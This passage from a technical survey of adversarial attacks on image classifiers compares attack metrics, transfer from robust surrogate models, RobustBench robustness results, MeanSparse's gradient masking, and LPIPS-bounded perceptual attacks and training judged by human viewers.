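Since success and visibility both matter, it is tempting to combine them in one number. Lee, Korgialas and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, multiply each success by the attacked image's SSIM, the structural similarity to its original, and average over all $N$ images:

$$\text{weighted success} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{SSIM}_i \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{image } i \text{ fools the model}].$$

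ARMOR is an attack in which language models choose settings for three older attacks, Carlini–Wagner, JSMA and stAdv, and blend the results. It targets deepfake detectors, which have only two classes, "real" and "fake". Lee and colleagues tested it on 710 fake images, and the table gives results for a detector whose gradients the attacks could not use.

| Attack | Success | Mean SSIM | Weighted success |
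|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | 39.6% | 0.701 | 0.280 |
| PGD part of AutoAttack | 19.6% | 0.563 | 0.108 |
| TI-FGSM | 15.1% | 0.907 | 0.136 |
| SimBA-DCT | 0.4% | 0.970 | 0.004 |

The weighting does change one ranking, moving TI-FGSM above the PGD attack. But ARMOR scores twice as high as TI-FGSM even though its images are much less similar to the originals. Across the table, SSIM varies by a factor of less than two and success by a factor of about a hundred, so the product depends mostly on success. The formula also gives the same score to an attack that always works at an SSIM of 0.3 and one that works 30% of the time without visibly changing the image, although the first is useless to an attacker who must not be noticed.

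ARMOR's search method makes this worse. It sets a floor for SSIM, but when it stops making progress it lowers the floor and raises the perturbation limit. When Lee and colleagues replaced the adaptive blending with a plain average of the three attacks, SSIM rose to 0.959 and success fell to 1%. Another reduced version had an SSIM of 0.810 but a success rate of only 0.6%, so distortion alone does not explain the gap. Still, these figures are not enough to tell how ARMOR would compare with TI-FGSM at equal SSIM, let alone at equal visibility, which SSIM measures poorly.

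A comparison would be more informative if it first set a limit on visibility, measured with human viewers, and counted only the successful attacks that stay below it. The invented table above uses this comparison, which doesn't require deciding how to weigh classifier errors against image similarity.

### A bound with its own scale

Sometimes the problem lies in the bound itself. Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, built an attack that describes a perturbation by overlapping striped patterns, each with its own place and stripe width. It limits the perturbation δ by

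$$\delta^{T} M \delta \le (\eta\,\varepsilon)^2,$$

where the matrix $M$ comes from the patterns. The rivals, AutoAttack and a frequency-based version of PGD called F-PGD, keep to an ordinary ℓ∞ bound, which is 4/255 in the main ImageNet test. The new attack gets η times 4/255.

The factor is not arbitrary. An ℓ∞ bound allows a cube of perturbations, and the new constraint allows an ellipsoid, a stretched ball. Kouni and colleagues choose η so that both have the same volume, which for $n$ values gives

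$$\eta = \sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi e}}\,\left(\pi n \det M\right)^{1/(2n)}.$$

However, equal volume is a weak form of fairness, because an attacker needs only one good perturbation. If $M$ left all directions equal, η would be about 108 for one colour channel of a 224×224 image, and the longest perturbation would have an ℓ2 length of 1.7, less than the 3.5 that the cube allows. But an ellipsoid that is ten times as long in half of its directions and a tenth as long in the rest has the same volume, and it allows perturbations of length 17 along the long directions. The constraint also sets no separate limit on any single colour value.

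The reported success rates are another reason for caution, because they are averages over attacks transferred between different robust models, under the same bound as the competing methods.

| Dataset and rivals' bound | Structure-aware attack | AutoAttack | F-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 63.4% | 30.9% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet, 8/255 | 63.5% | 41.6% | 39.7% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 85.1% | 44.4% | 46.0% |
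| CIFAR-100, 16/255 | 83.8% | 64.9% | 58.5% |

When the bound doubles, the rival attacks gain between 8 and 21 points, while the new attack gains nothing on ImageNet and loses a little on CIFAR-100. One possible explanation is that even the smaller bound hardly restricts the new attack, though it tightly restricts the rivals it is compared with. A curve starting at much smaller values of ηε would show whether this is correct.

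The choice of comparison methods also favors the structure-aware attack, since AutoAttack is designed to test one model directly and makes no provision for transfer. But the structure-aware attack took only 20 steps, the same as F-PGD, and far less computation than AutoAttack, so extra searching does not explain its lead. Kouni and colleagues also show example images on which it has a higher SSIM than the other attacks, but they did not have viewers judge the images. The experiment establishes that perturbations of this shape transfer well between robust models, but not whether they do so at the same visibility as a 4/255 attack.

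### Transfer from robust models

A transfer score depends on the attack, the target model and the surrogate, which is the model the attacker uses to build the images. Awad and colleagues found that the surrogate's training has a large effect on this score.

They used 36 network designs, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. For the main transfer test, they chose four small designs as surrogates and eight large ones as targets, again in both versions. They ran MIG with an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the targets' remaining accuracy. On unaltered photographs, the robust targets averaged 64.3% accuracy and the standard ones 78.3%, so the table below also gives the share of this clean accuracy that each group lost.

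| Surrogate and target | Accuracy left | Errors among all images | Share of clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust to robust | 13.2% | 86.8% | 80% |
| Robust to standard | 26.6% | 73.4% | 66% |
| Standard to standard | 32.9% | 67.1% | 58% |
| Standard to robust | 48.1% | 51.9% | 25% |

Images made on robust surrogates did more damage to both kinds of target, and the difference is very large for robust targets. In the last row, an attack that reduces the targets' accuracy by a quarter appears to succeed on more than half of the images because of the denominator used to calculate the success rate.

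Awad and colleagues explain the result by the image features the networks use. They mapped which pixels contributed most to a prediction and found that, for a photograph of an ostrich, a robust network relied on the head, body and legs, while its standard counterpart relied on feather texture and parts of the background. Different networks are more likely to share shape features than texture or background features, so a perturbation that disrupts the bird's shape should fool more of them. The explanation is plausible but rests on a few example maps.

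Standard surrogates sometimes work better than robust ones when the target has a closely related design. Images made on the standard DenseNet121 reduced the accuracy of the standard DenseNet201, a larger network of the same family, to 8.5%, compared with 12.0% for images made on the robust DenseNet121. An attacker who knows the target's family and knows that it was not adversarially trained may therefore do better with a standard surrogate.

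The size of the perturbations limits what the study proves about robust models. The networks were trained to resist changes of 2/255, but the attack used changes eight times as large (16/255), so the results do not contradict that robustness. A perturbation of this size aimed at an object's shape may well be visible, and no viewers judged the images.

Transfer scores for two attacks are comparable only if both attacks use the same surrogates, trained in the same way. Otherwise, a mediocre attack on a robust surrogate can beat a better one on a standard surrogate. Testing with only standard surrogates can also overstate a model's robustness, as it did for Mądry and colleagues' early network. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* by default builds its images on a standard ResNet-50 and tests them on targets that include adversarially trained models. Attacks transfer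 least well in this pairing of a standard surrogate with a robust target, out of the four possible pairings.

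## Small norm-bounded attacks on adversarially trained models

Adversarial training makes small attacks much less successful but does not stop them, even when the attacker stays within the bound used in training. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255, known attacks fool the best models on about 22% of the images that those models classify correctly without an attack. On CIFAR-100 the share is above 40%. On ImageNet, where the usual bound is 4/255, it is a little over 20% for the best models on the leaderboard. A model trained without adversarial training gets every image wrong under the same kind of attack.

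With clean accuracy $C$ and robust accuracy $R$, the success rate among images first classified correctly is $(C-R)/C$.

### The best results so far

RobustBench gives two robust accuracies for each model, the score under AutoAttack and a "best known" figure, which is lower if somebody has found a stronger attack on that model. The table uses the best known figures as of April 2026 for CIFAR and the AutoAttack scores for ImageNet. It also includes two results that the leaderboard does not list.

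| Dataset and bound | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Success among images first classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard model | 94.78% | 0.00% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues (first on the leaderboard) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 (not listed) | 95.76% | 74.97% | 22% |
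| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 (first on the leaderboard) | 75.22% | 42.66% | 43% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 (not listed) | 82.45% | 44.07% | 47% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% | 21% |

The leaderboard is a little out of date, since none of its CIFAR entries is newer than 2024. Wu, Song and colleagues report the two unlisted results in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), and ran AutoAttack themselves. Of the two CIFAR-100 models in the table, theirs has the higher robust accuracy, but attacks on it also succeed more often. This is because its clean accuracy is seven points higher, and an attacker can still cause it to misclassify most of the additional images it gets right.

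The ImageNet figure comes from Bunzel's count of leaderboard models. It probably understates the best published result, because *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports new AutoAttack records on ImageNet for a much larger network, ViT-g, trained on the web-scale dataset DataComp-1B.

CIFAR-100 is harder to defend than CIFAR-10 under the same bound. Both have the same number of training images, but CIFAR-100 divides them among ten times as many classes, which leaves only 500 per class and gives an attacker 99 wrong classes to aim for instead of nine. The ImageNet rate looks similar to the CIFAR-10 rate only because the attacker is allowed to change each pixel value half as much.

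### Four ImageNet models under the same attack

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) compares four robust ImageNet models on one random sample of 1,000 validation images. All four were adversarially trained with three PGD steps at an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255. ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. ViT-B/16 and Swin-L are transformers, which split the image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to combine information between them.

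| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack | AutoAttack success among images first classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% | 41% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% | 33% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% | 24% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% | 22% |

With 1,000 images, each success rate has a margin of error of three to four points, so the difference between Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L may be due to chance. The difference between either of them and ResNet-101 is far too large to be due to chance.

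An attacker who can choose which photograph to alter has an easier task than these averages suggest. Attacks on Swin-L succeed for about one in five of the photographs it classifies correctly. But people may still notice a change within 4/255, as the panda photograph in Sen and colleagues' experiment showed.

### Why MeanSparse is not the CIFAR-10 record

The highest AutoAttack score on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard is 75.28%, with 93.60% clean accuracy, which gives an attack success rate of about 20%. It belongs to MeanSparse, which Amini and co-workers published in 2024. MeanSparse is not a way of training. It adds a step to a network that has already gone through adversarial training, and this step removes small variations in the network's internal activations. For an activation $a$ in a channel with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the step outputs

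$$\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu| \le \alpha\sigma,\\ a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the mean is 0.40 and the threshold $\alpha\sigma$ is 0.05. An activation of 0.43 becomes 0.40. If an attack pushes it down to 0.37, it still becomes 0.40, so the perturbation has no effect. An activation of 0.60 stays unchanged. The idea is that small variations around the mean contribute little to classifying ordinary images but help carry an adversarial perturbation through the network.

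The same step also masks the gradient, which is zero wherever the step replaces an activation by the mean. As with rounded pixel values, an attacker can get around this by computing the gradient as if the step were absent. RobustBench lists results for this attack with APGD, a search that AutoAttack also uses.

| Network that MeanSparse was added to | Without MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, adaptive attack |
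|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases (RobustBench for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), the network with MeanSparse is slightly less robust than the network without it. The apparent gains of one to two points therefore seem to come from a weaker attack rather than a more robust model. The adaptive attack has a 22% success rate against the best MeanSparse model, about the same as against its competitors. The ImageNet score of 62.12% is an AutoAttack score for a network that also uses MeanSparse, so it may overstate robustness too.

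Like MeanSparse, another CIFAR-10 entry looked more robust under AutoAttack than it was. It adds a block based on differential equations to an existing robust network. Its accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack alone, but perturbations made on the original network and transferred to the new one lowered this to 64.20%, below the original network's 66.56%.

### What raised robust accuracy

The best CIFAR-10 result has risen by about 30 points since the model of Mądry and colleagues. Newer models usually differ from older ones in several ways, so comparing leaderboard positions does not show which change helped. The table pairs models that differ in one main respect, using results from RobustBench and Wu and colleagues. A WideResNet is a convolutional network named for its depth and width. For example, WideResNet-70-16 has 70 layers, each 16 times as wide as in the basic design.

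| Main change | Models compared on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extra real training images | WideResNet-70-16, 2020 | 57.1% → 65.9% |
| Better generated images (and half as many) | WideResNet-70-16, 2021 and 2023 | 66.1% → 70.7% |
| 36 million → 267 million parameters | WideResNet-28-10 and 70-16, 100 million generated images | 63.4% → 66.1% |
| Transformer instead of convolutional network | WideResNet-70-16 and ViT-B/2, 50 million generated images | 70.7% → 71.3% |
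| 85 million → 302 million parameters | ViT-B/2 and ViT-L/2, 2,000 passes | 71.3% → 72.2% |
| 2,000 → 10,000 training passes | ViT-L/2 | 72.2% → 75.0% |

Data made the largest difference. The extra real images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a much larger collection that includes CIFAR-10 as a labelled subset. Researchers later turned to images from generative models. Zekai Wang and co-workers (2023) trained on 50 million images from EDM, a newer diffusion model. Their accuracy under attack was more than four points higher than that of an earlier team, which had used the same network and number of training passes but 100 million images from an older generator. Clean accuracy also rose, from 88.7% to 93.3%. Bartoldson and colleagues later used 300 million images of still higher quality.

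Wu and colleagues tested the value of generated images more directly by varying the share of these images in the training data. For each share, they trained the smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, for 1,000 passes and attacked it with 40 steps of PGD, which is weaker than AutoAttack.

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
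| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

A network trained only on images generated by a diffusion model did almost as well as one trained on the best mixture of real and generated images. The diffusion model had been trained on the CIFAR-10 training images, so it could produce new combinations of what they contain. These gave the classifier many more examples from which to learn to resist attacks.

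The advantage of transformers is less clear. Trained on the same images for the same number of passes, ViT-B/2 beat WideResNet-70-16 by only 0.6 points, and about half of that lead came from a different setting of TRADES, the form of adversarial training that both used. ViT-B/2 is at least more efficient, with a third of the parameters and a little over half the computation per image. Wu and colleagues also checked whether their choice of optimiser explained the result, but switching a small WideResNet to the same optimiser changed its robust accuracy by only 0.1 points.

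Their record also took five times as many training passes. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WideResNet for just as long, with more and better generated images, and reached 73.71%. The transformer scored 1.3 points higher despite poorer data, which is some evidence for its design, though nobody has trained both models on identical data for that long.

On ImageNet the pattern is similar. Swin-L beats ResNet-101 by 20 points, but it is more than four times as large. ResNet-101 also had a shorter training schedule, while the other three models had 300 passes over the training images and stronger augmentation, such as random crops and colour changes. ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network with nearly the same size and a similar training recipe to Swin-L, scores within about two points of it. Size and recipe therefore seem to matter more than whether the network uses attention. Singh, Croce and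 Hein (2023) likewise found that a better training scheme helped several kinds of network. They also replaced the first layer, which in many designs cuts the image straight into patches, with a few small convolutions. This improved robustness to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, which the models had not been trained against.

### Why errors remain inside the bound

Under attack, the best transformer misclassifies 25% of CIFAR-10 images. It gets 4.2% wrong before any attack, and an attacker can make it misclassify another 20.8% with perturbations within 8/255. Adversarial training is supposed to eliminate these additional errors but doesn't, for several reasons.

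The simplest reason these attacks still succeed is that adversarial training may not fully work even on the training images. The network has to classify every image in a cube around each photograph correctly, which requires learning a much more complicated function than classifying only the photograph itself. If the network is too small or training stops too soon, some of those cubes will still contain images it misclassifies.

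Success on the training images also may not carry over to new ones. The cubes around two images overlap only if every colour value differs by at most 16/255, and two different photographs almost always differ by more than that in at least one value. Training therefore almost never covers any of the cube around a test image, so the network has to generalise from the cubes it was trained on.

In robust overfitting, accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising as training continues, but accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then falls. The network is learning the particular training images and the perturbations around them rather than features that generalise to new images. Clean test accuracy can keep improving during this decline, so anyone who monitors only clean accuracy will miss the problem.

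One remedy for robust overfitting is early stopping. Wang and co-workers set aside the first 1,024 training images, attacked them with 40 steps of PGD after every pass, and kept the best-performing version of the network. Another remedy is to soften the labels. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which hard labels, which put all the probability on one class, often led to robust overfitting. With a smoothing of 0.4 on ten classes, the target becomes 64% for the correct class and 4% for each of the others, so training pushes the network less towards extreme confidence on attacked images.

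Generated data reduce overfitting because the network sees each image fewer times. If one pass means 50,000 images, a network trained for 2,000 passes on the original data sees every photograph 2,000 times, each time with a new perturbation. If four fifths of the images instead come from a pool of 50 million, it sees each generated image fewer than two times on average. Wu and colleagues did not use early stopping, and training five times longer still improved their results. Label smoothing added only about half a point in their tests, probably because there was little overfitting left to prevent. With so much data, performance seems to be limited by how well the network fits the training set rather than by how well it generalises, which would explain why larger networks and longer training have kept helping.

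The training attack is also weaker than the test attack. Gonçalves and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with ten PGD steps and without generated images. The network's clean accuracy was 85.0%.

| Attack on the ResNet-18 at 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 57.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 49.1% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.5% |
| AutoAttack | 44.3% |

A network can resist nearly all the perturbations it was trained on and still fail on others within the same norm bound. One defence, a module that rescales activations, raised accuracy by 9.5 points under 20-step PGD but only 3.0 points under AutoAttack. Testing with PGD alone would have made the improvement look about three times as large.

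AutoAttack may miss perturbations too, but for one small network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, this could change the measured robust accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. There is a proof that no perturbation within 8/255 changes the network's answer on 32.24% of the test images, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%. This guarantee comes with a clean accuracy of only 44.73%. The leading models have no such proofs, so their true robust accuracy could be lower than the table shows.

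Bartoldson and colleagues examined whether some of the remaining errors occur on attacked images that people also no longer recognize as their original class. More data and larger models could not remove such errors.

### Attacks larger than the training bound

A model trained at 8/255 loses robust accuracy gradually as the attack bound ε rises past 8/255. For each test image, let $r$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the model err, with $r = 0$ if it errs already. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of images with $r > \epsilon$, so it falls as ε passes each image's $r$. Training pushes $r$ above 8/255 for as many images as it can, but the loss does not depend on larger perturbations, so an image with $r$ at 8.1/255 satisfies the training objective as well as one with $r$ at 30/255.

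Gonçalves and colleagues plotted this curve for their ResNet-18, trained at 8/255, under 20 steps of PGD with bounds from 2/255 to 64/255. Accuracy is high at 2/255, drops to 49.1% at the training bound and keeps falling beyond it. They also plotted the same network with their module added. The two curves are close at 2/255, where the attack is too weak to have much effect, and furthest apart around 16/255, twice the training bound. At 64/255 an attacker can change every colour value by up to a quarter of its range, which distorts the images so much that classifying them becomes extremely difficult for both networks.

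The protection from adversarial training can fall quickly as the perturbation bound grows. Awad and colleagues' robust DenseNet121 lost almost all of its protection at two and a half times its training bound. Doubling the bound from 8/255 to 16/255 raised AutoAttack's success rate by about 20 percentage points in Kouni and colleagues' transfer tests on robust CIFAR-100 models.

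## Attacks outside the training bound, judged by people

Adversarial training under an ℓ∞ bound covers a small cube of images around each photograph, and many changes that people overlook fall outside that cube. A bound of 8/255 lets each pixel value change by at most 8 steps on the 0–255 scale. A warp that slides a sharp edge by half a pixel can change the values along it by 90 steps, yet few people would notice the shift. A faint green tint on a wall can change thousands of values by 20 steps each. The training loss does not depend on such images, so training does not push the network to classify them correctly.

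Widening the cube to contain the shifted edge would also let an attacker change every value by more than a third of its range, which is enough to hide or replace what many pictures show. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) generalizes the problem by defining a threat function $d(x,\delta)$, which assigns a number to every perturbation δ of an image $x$. The attacker may use any δ with $d(x,\delta)\le\varepsilon$. An ℓp norm is the special case that ignores $x$, so it treats a change to a wall like the same change to a face. The paper adds that robust accuracy measures stability rather than correctness. If the threat function allows too many perturbations, the classifier has to keep its answer even where the right answer has changed.

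In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built ImageNet-UA, a set of attacks that includes four new ones, and used it to test defended ImageNet models that had not been trained on these attacks. The defences of the time gave little protection.

### An attack limited by LPIPS

In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw and colleagues try to cover all changes that people cannot see with a single threat model. Ideally the attacker could use any image whose true perceptual distance from the original is below the threshold of visibility. Nobody can compute that distance, so they replace it with LPIPS, the image distance computed from a network's activations. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of all these activations, scaled and joined into one vector, an image $x'$ is allowed when

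$$d(x,x') = \|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2 \le \varepsilon .$$

They call this the neural perceptual threat model. Their version of LPIPS leaves out the weights fitted to human judgements and takes a square root, so its values are not comparable with ordinary LPIPS scores.

Within this limit the attacker wants the highest loss, here the number of points by which the best wrong class leads the correct one. The difficulty is to choose a good step. Under an ℓ∞ bound the best step is the sign of the gradient, but under LPIPS some directions use up the allowance much faster than others. The first attack, Perceptual PGD (PPGD), measures this with the Jacobian $J$, the matrix that gives the change in each activation when a colour value changes slightly. The best small step is then proportional to

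$$(J^{\top}J)^{-1}\,\nabla L .$$

Suppose two directions raise the loss equally fast, but a unit step changes the activations by 10 in the first and by 1 in the second. The formula divides the gradient by 100 in the first direction and by 1 in the second, so the attack moves a hundred times as far in the second. The real matrix is too large to invert, so the program approximates the step with a few rounds of a standard method for solving linear equations. If the image ends up outside the limit, the program moves it back inside.

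The second attack, the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), turns the limit into a penalty and maximises

$$L(x') - \lambda\,\max\left(0,\; d(x,x')-\varepsilon\right).$$

The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows steadily outside it. LPA starts with λ at 0.01, multiplies it by ten whenever the result lies outside the limit, and runs up to five rounds. It then projects the image back inside the limit if necessary.

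Both attacks search for changes that raise the loss a lot but the LPIPS distance only a little. They could therefore find changes that people easily notice but that have a low LPIPS distance, and only a test with human viewers can rule this out.

### What viewers noticed

Laidlaw and colleagues ran such a test on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants saw one image for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then another image for one second, and answered whether the two images were the same or different. The team collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. The photographs came from ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet.

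Besides PPGD and LPA, the study included five older attacks: ℓ∞, ℓ2, the warping attack stAdv, ReColorAdv and JPEG. ReColorAdv applies one colour function to the whole picture, so all pixels of the same colour change alike. The JPEG attack alters the frequency coefficients that encode a picture in a JPEG file. The study ran each attack at three bounds. It tested each older attack on a classifier trained to resist that attack, and tested both PPGD and LPA on one trained against LPIPS-limited changes. In each table cell, the first number is the share of pairs that participants called "different", and the second is the classifier's error rate under attack.

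| Attack | Small bound | Medium bound | Large bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ (2/255, 4/255, 8/255) | 7% / 30.4% | 11% / 44.3% | 39% / 55.7% |
| ℓ2 | 8% / 40.6% | 12% / 59.0% | 51% / 88.5% |
| JPEG | 6% / 19.5% | 16% / 25.2% | 51% / 44.0% |
| stAdv | 8% / 28.1% | 17% / 34.7% | 37% / 55.4% |
| ReColorAdv | 14% / 14.8% | 42% / 30.8% | 75% / 71.1% |
| PPGD | 7% / 47.9% | 9% / 68.6% | 25% / 91.8% |
| LPA | 14% / 76.5% | 27% / 98.4% | 45% / 100.0% |

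Participants reported a difference in 4.1% of identical pairs, so the small bounds of most attacks come close to invisible under these conditions. The conditions made differences harder to notice, because participants saw each image only briefly and never side by side. They still reported a difference in 39% of the pairs at ℓ∞ 8/255, which is consistent with Sen and colleagues' finding that this bound is often visible on photographs of normal size.

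The error rates include images that the classifier got wrong before any attack. The ℓ∞-trained model misclassifies 18.3% of clean photographs, so its 44.3% error rate at 4/255 corresponds to an attack success rate of about 32% among images it originally classified correctly. By the same calculation, PPGD at its small bound succeeds about 31% of the time against a perceptually trained model. This is some of the best evidence that barely noticeable changes outside the usual norms can fool a robust model. LPA is a stronger attack. The paper calls it imperceptible at the medium bound, but participants called 27% of those pairs "different", more than six times the rate for identical pairs.

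At equal visibility, the ℓ2 attack causes more errors than the other older attacks, and PPGD and LPA cause even more. This ranking depends on the defences as well as the attacks, because each older attack was tested on a different classifier, and PPGD and LPA were tested on a perceptually trained one. An attack can rank high just because training against it works badly.

LPIPS computed with AlexNet, averaged over each attack and bound, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of "different" answers. But at the medium bound, PPGD and LPA had the same LPIPS limit of 0.5, and participants noticed LPA three times as often as PPGD. Either LPA gets closer to the limit, or its changes are more visible than their LPIPS distance indicates.

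### Training against the LPIPS attack

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues but replaces the cube around each image with the set of images within an LPIPS limit. The inner attack is a faster version of LPA that raises λ from 1 to 10 in a single run and omits the final projection. Some training images therefore exceed the limit, which is harmless in training, though it would be a flaw in a test. LPIPS can take its activations from a fixed AlexNet or from the classifier being trained. If it uses the classifier, the distance changes during training.

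Laidlaw and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100 in different ways and attacked all of them at the medium bounds. The table gives their accuracy. The PAT model is the one that uses its own activations.

| Attack | Standard model | ℓ∞-trained | ℓ2-trained | PAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 81.7% | 75.3% | 72.6% |
| ℓ∞ 4/255 | 0.0% | 55.7% | 46.1% | 45.0% |
| ℓ2 | 0.0% | 3.7% | 41.0% | 37.7% |
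| JPEG | 0.0% | 10.8% | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| stAdv | 0.0% | 4.6% | 22.8% | 51.3% |
| ReColorAdv | 2.4% | 37.5% | 31.2% | 45.1% |
| Worst of these five on each image | 0.0% | 0.5% | 12.3% | 32.5% |
| PPGD | 0.0% | 1.5% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| LPA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.4% |

The ℓ∞-trained model keeps 55.7% accuracy inside its own bound and 37.5% under ReColorAdv, but no more than 10.8% under any of the other attacks. An ℓ2 attack and a slight warp each fool it on about 95% of the photographs it originally classified correctly. Participants in the human study called only 12% of the ℓ2 pairs and 17% of the warped pairs "different". Those pairs came from attacks on other classifiers, but with the same bounds. The model's ℓ∞ accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide to how it handles changes that people tend to miss.

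Training under ℓ2 transfers better, particularly to the JPEG attack. PAT does best overall, scoring 32.5% against the worst of the five attacks, although it was trained against none of them. The tradeoff is weaker robustness within the narrow bounds, where it scores about 11 points lower than the ℓ∞-trained model under ℓ∞ attack.

The pattern is similar on CIFAR-10. The ℓ∞-trained model has 49.0% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, 4.8% under stAdv and 1.0% against the worst of four attacks (ℓ∞, ℓ2, stAdv and ReColorAdv). PAT with AlexNet reaches 27.8% against the worst of the four. Training on whichever of the four attacks does the most damage to each image gave 21.4% and took about four times as long as PAT. The resulting model had only 1.1% accuracy under LPA, which was not used in its training.

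How well PAT generalises to "unseen" attacks depends on what counts as unseen. Laidlaw and colleagues found that nearly every ImageNet-100 photograph vulnerable to the ℓ2 or warping attack was also vulnerable to LPA, so training against LPA already covers most of the photographs those two attacks can fool. They also found that, on CIFAR-10, the test images' LPIPS distances, measured with AlexNet, were on average only 13% larger than the training limit of 1. When they lowered the limit to 0.7, accuracy against the worst of the four attacks fell from 27.8% to 16.7%.

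In another experiment, PAT with AlexNet resisted stAdv better than a model trained on stAdv, with 64.5% accuracy against 53.9%. But doubling the bound in the stAdv training raised that model's accuracy at the original bound to 76.1%. Part of PAT's advantage therefore comes from training on larger changes, and the rest comes from using a distance that measures very different kinds of change on a common scale. Under ℓ∞ or ℓ2, a warp and a recolouring that are equally hard to see can have very different sizes.

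The last row of the table shows that PAT models remain vulnerable when the attacker optimises against LPIPS directly. The most robust ImageNet-100 model kept 2.4% accuracy under this attack. At the smaller LPA bound, where participants noticed 14% of the changes, the error rate was still 76.5%.

### Later work on unforeseen attacks

Researchers have since turned to attackers who change their methods over time. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) proposes to keep training a model so that it stays robust as new attacks appear. This approach does not try to prepare for every attack in advance, so the model is exposed to a new attack until the defender learns of it. The paper also cites MultiRobustBench, a benchmark that scores models against several kinds of attack.

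Reznik and colleagues tested current robust models with pictures that have no original and therefore no perturbation to bound. They searched the inputs of BigGAN, a network that generates pictures of ImageNet classes, for ones that produce images two robust classifiers confidently label differently, for example as a lion and a race car. They used an evolutionary search method called CMA-ES, which needs only the classifiers' outputs, so masked gradients cannot hinder it. In each round it proposes 22 candidate inputs, scores them by how strongly each classifier favours its target class, and shifts towards the better ones.

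The team made 1,008 such pictures with the four ImageNet models trained at 4/255 compared in the previous section. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten judgements per picture. Each model's classifications matched the participants' choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made with it, while a person's choice matched that of the majority of the other participants 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

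The study's design partly explains the near-chance figures. The two classifiers always give opposite answers, so a participant agrees with exactly one of them on every picture, and the average over the four models must be about 50%. It is more informative that no model did clearly better than the others, even though people agreed on a class for most pictures.

Seventeen other robust models from RobustBench give a fairer test because they were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with the participants 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The models match human judgement to some extent, but the 14-point gap shows that ℓ∞ training leaves large differences on unusual pictures. The participants judged only what the pictures showed, not whether they would pass as genuine photographs, and Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that the pictures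 do not always look natural.

### Six unrestricted attacks on a robust ResNet-50

Fazlija and colleagues directly studied the authenticity of images made by attacks that no pixel norm limits. They used three recolouring attacks (SemanticAdv, cAdv and Natural Color Fool) and three diffusion-based attacks (DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA). The target was an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Hadi Salman and co-workers published in 2020. According to RobustBench, it was the most robust ResNet-50 at ℓ∞ 4/255.

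The team chose the photographs from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They first removed any that showed no ImageNet object or more than one, since a classifier that names the second object has not made an error. They then kept the images that the target classified correctly with the most confidence, about five per class, and inspected these by hand for watermarks, filters, coloured borders and other signs of editing, cropping or replacing pictures where they could. This left 2,966 photographs. The team ran every attack on all of them and showed participants only the altered images that fooled the target.

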